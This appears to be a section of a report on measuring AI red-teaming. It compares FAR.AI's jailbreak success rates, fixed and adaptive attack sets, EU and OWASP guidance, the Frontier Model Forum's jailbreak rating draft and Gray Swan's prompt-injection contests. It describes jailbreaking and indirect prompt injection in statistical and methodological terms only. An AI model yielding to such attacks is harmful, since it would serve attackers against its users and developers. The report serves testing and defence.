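Fixed tests are easy to repeat but go stale, while adaptive tests stay difficult but another team may not be able to reproduce them. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 6.3 and 1.8 per cent of the combinations tried. Its expert-guided attacks produced 385 and 231, or 77 and 46 per cent. Another team could repeat the random search with new combinations and expect similar results, but most of the jailbreaks came from the attacks that depended on the experts.

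Keeping the prompts, replies and model version from each successful attack lets an auditor confirm that it worked, even if nobody could repeat the search that found it. This doesn't help when the search found nothing, because a weak team would leave the same empty record as a strong team testing a robust model.

A standard could therefore give two scores. The first would come from a fixed set of attacks and show whether a model had become better or worse since the last version. The second would come from a search with a fixed budget, preferably by two or more teams, and show how well the model resisted new attacks. The second score should carry more weight in release decisions, since real attackers won't limit themselves to the fixed set.

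The fixed set would still need replacing from time to time. To connect the old scores to the new ones, testers could run both sets on an open model whose weights never change. Suppose the old set succeeds on 20 per cent of goals against this reference model and the new set on 35 per cent. A product that scores 30 per cent on the new set may then be safer than one that scored 22 per cent on the old set. But one reference model isn't enough, because the new attacks may outperform the old ones by much more on some models than on others, as the difference between small and large models in MLCommons' results suggests.

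### What official and industry guidance asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Neither sets a maximum attack success rate for a model. NIST's taxonomy of attacks leaves testers to decide which attacker to simulate.

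OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is more practical. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, divides a red-teaming project into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair. The manual covers models, applications, agents and multimodal interfaces, and OWASP asks for reproducible findings. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the manual's measures include attack success rate, false-positive rate and pass@k, which normally means the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Two teams that chose different goals, judges and values of *k* could follow all eight phases and still get results that can't be compared.

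The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a way to rate individual jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that a jailbreak gets 0 to 3 points each for how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets 0 for added capability. The same jailbreak's score could therefore fall as other tools improve, which would make ratings from different years hard to compare.

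The draft focuses on cyberattacks. It rates jailbreaks that someone has already found but doesn't specify how hard a tester should look for them. The Forum advises against relying on the draft before the consultation closes on 21 December 2026.

### Open contests

Contests attract people a testing team would not have thought to hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company relaunched the site in October 2026 with a $300,000 competition in indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

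In public contests, participants attack models with safeguards. In private contests, vetted participants who have signed nondisclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent under test. Anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour is barred from this and future contests.

A contest doesn't control how much effort goes into attacking each model. A model may survive because it is robust, or because contestants spent their time on easier prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A model might therefore seem safer than last year's partly because fewer skilled people attacked it. To allow for this, organisers would have to publish how many people tried each scenario, how many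 attempts they made and how long they spent.

Contests can also supply attacks for a fixed test. Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a contest in which 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other languages. The organisers reduced these to 4,216 validated tests and published them in July 2026. They gave no model results, so the tests don't yet show which models are weakest in these languages.
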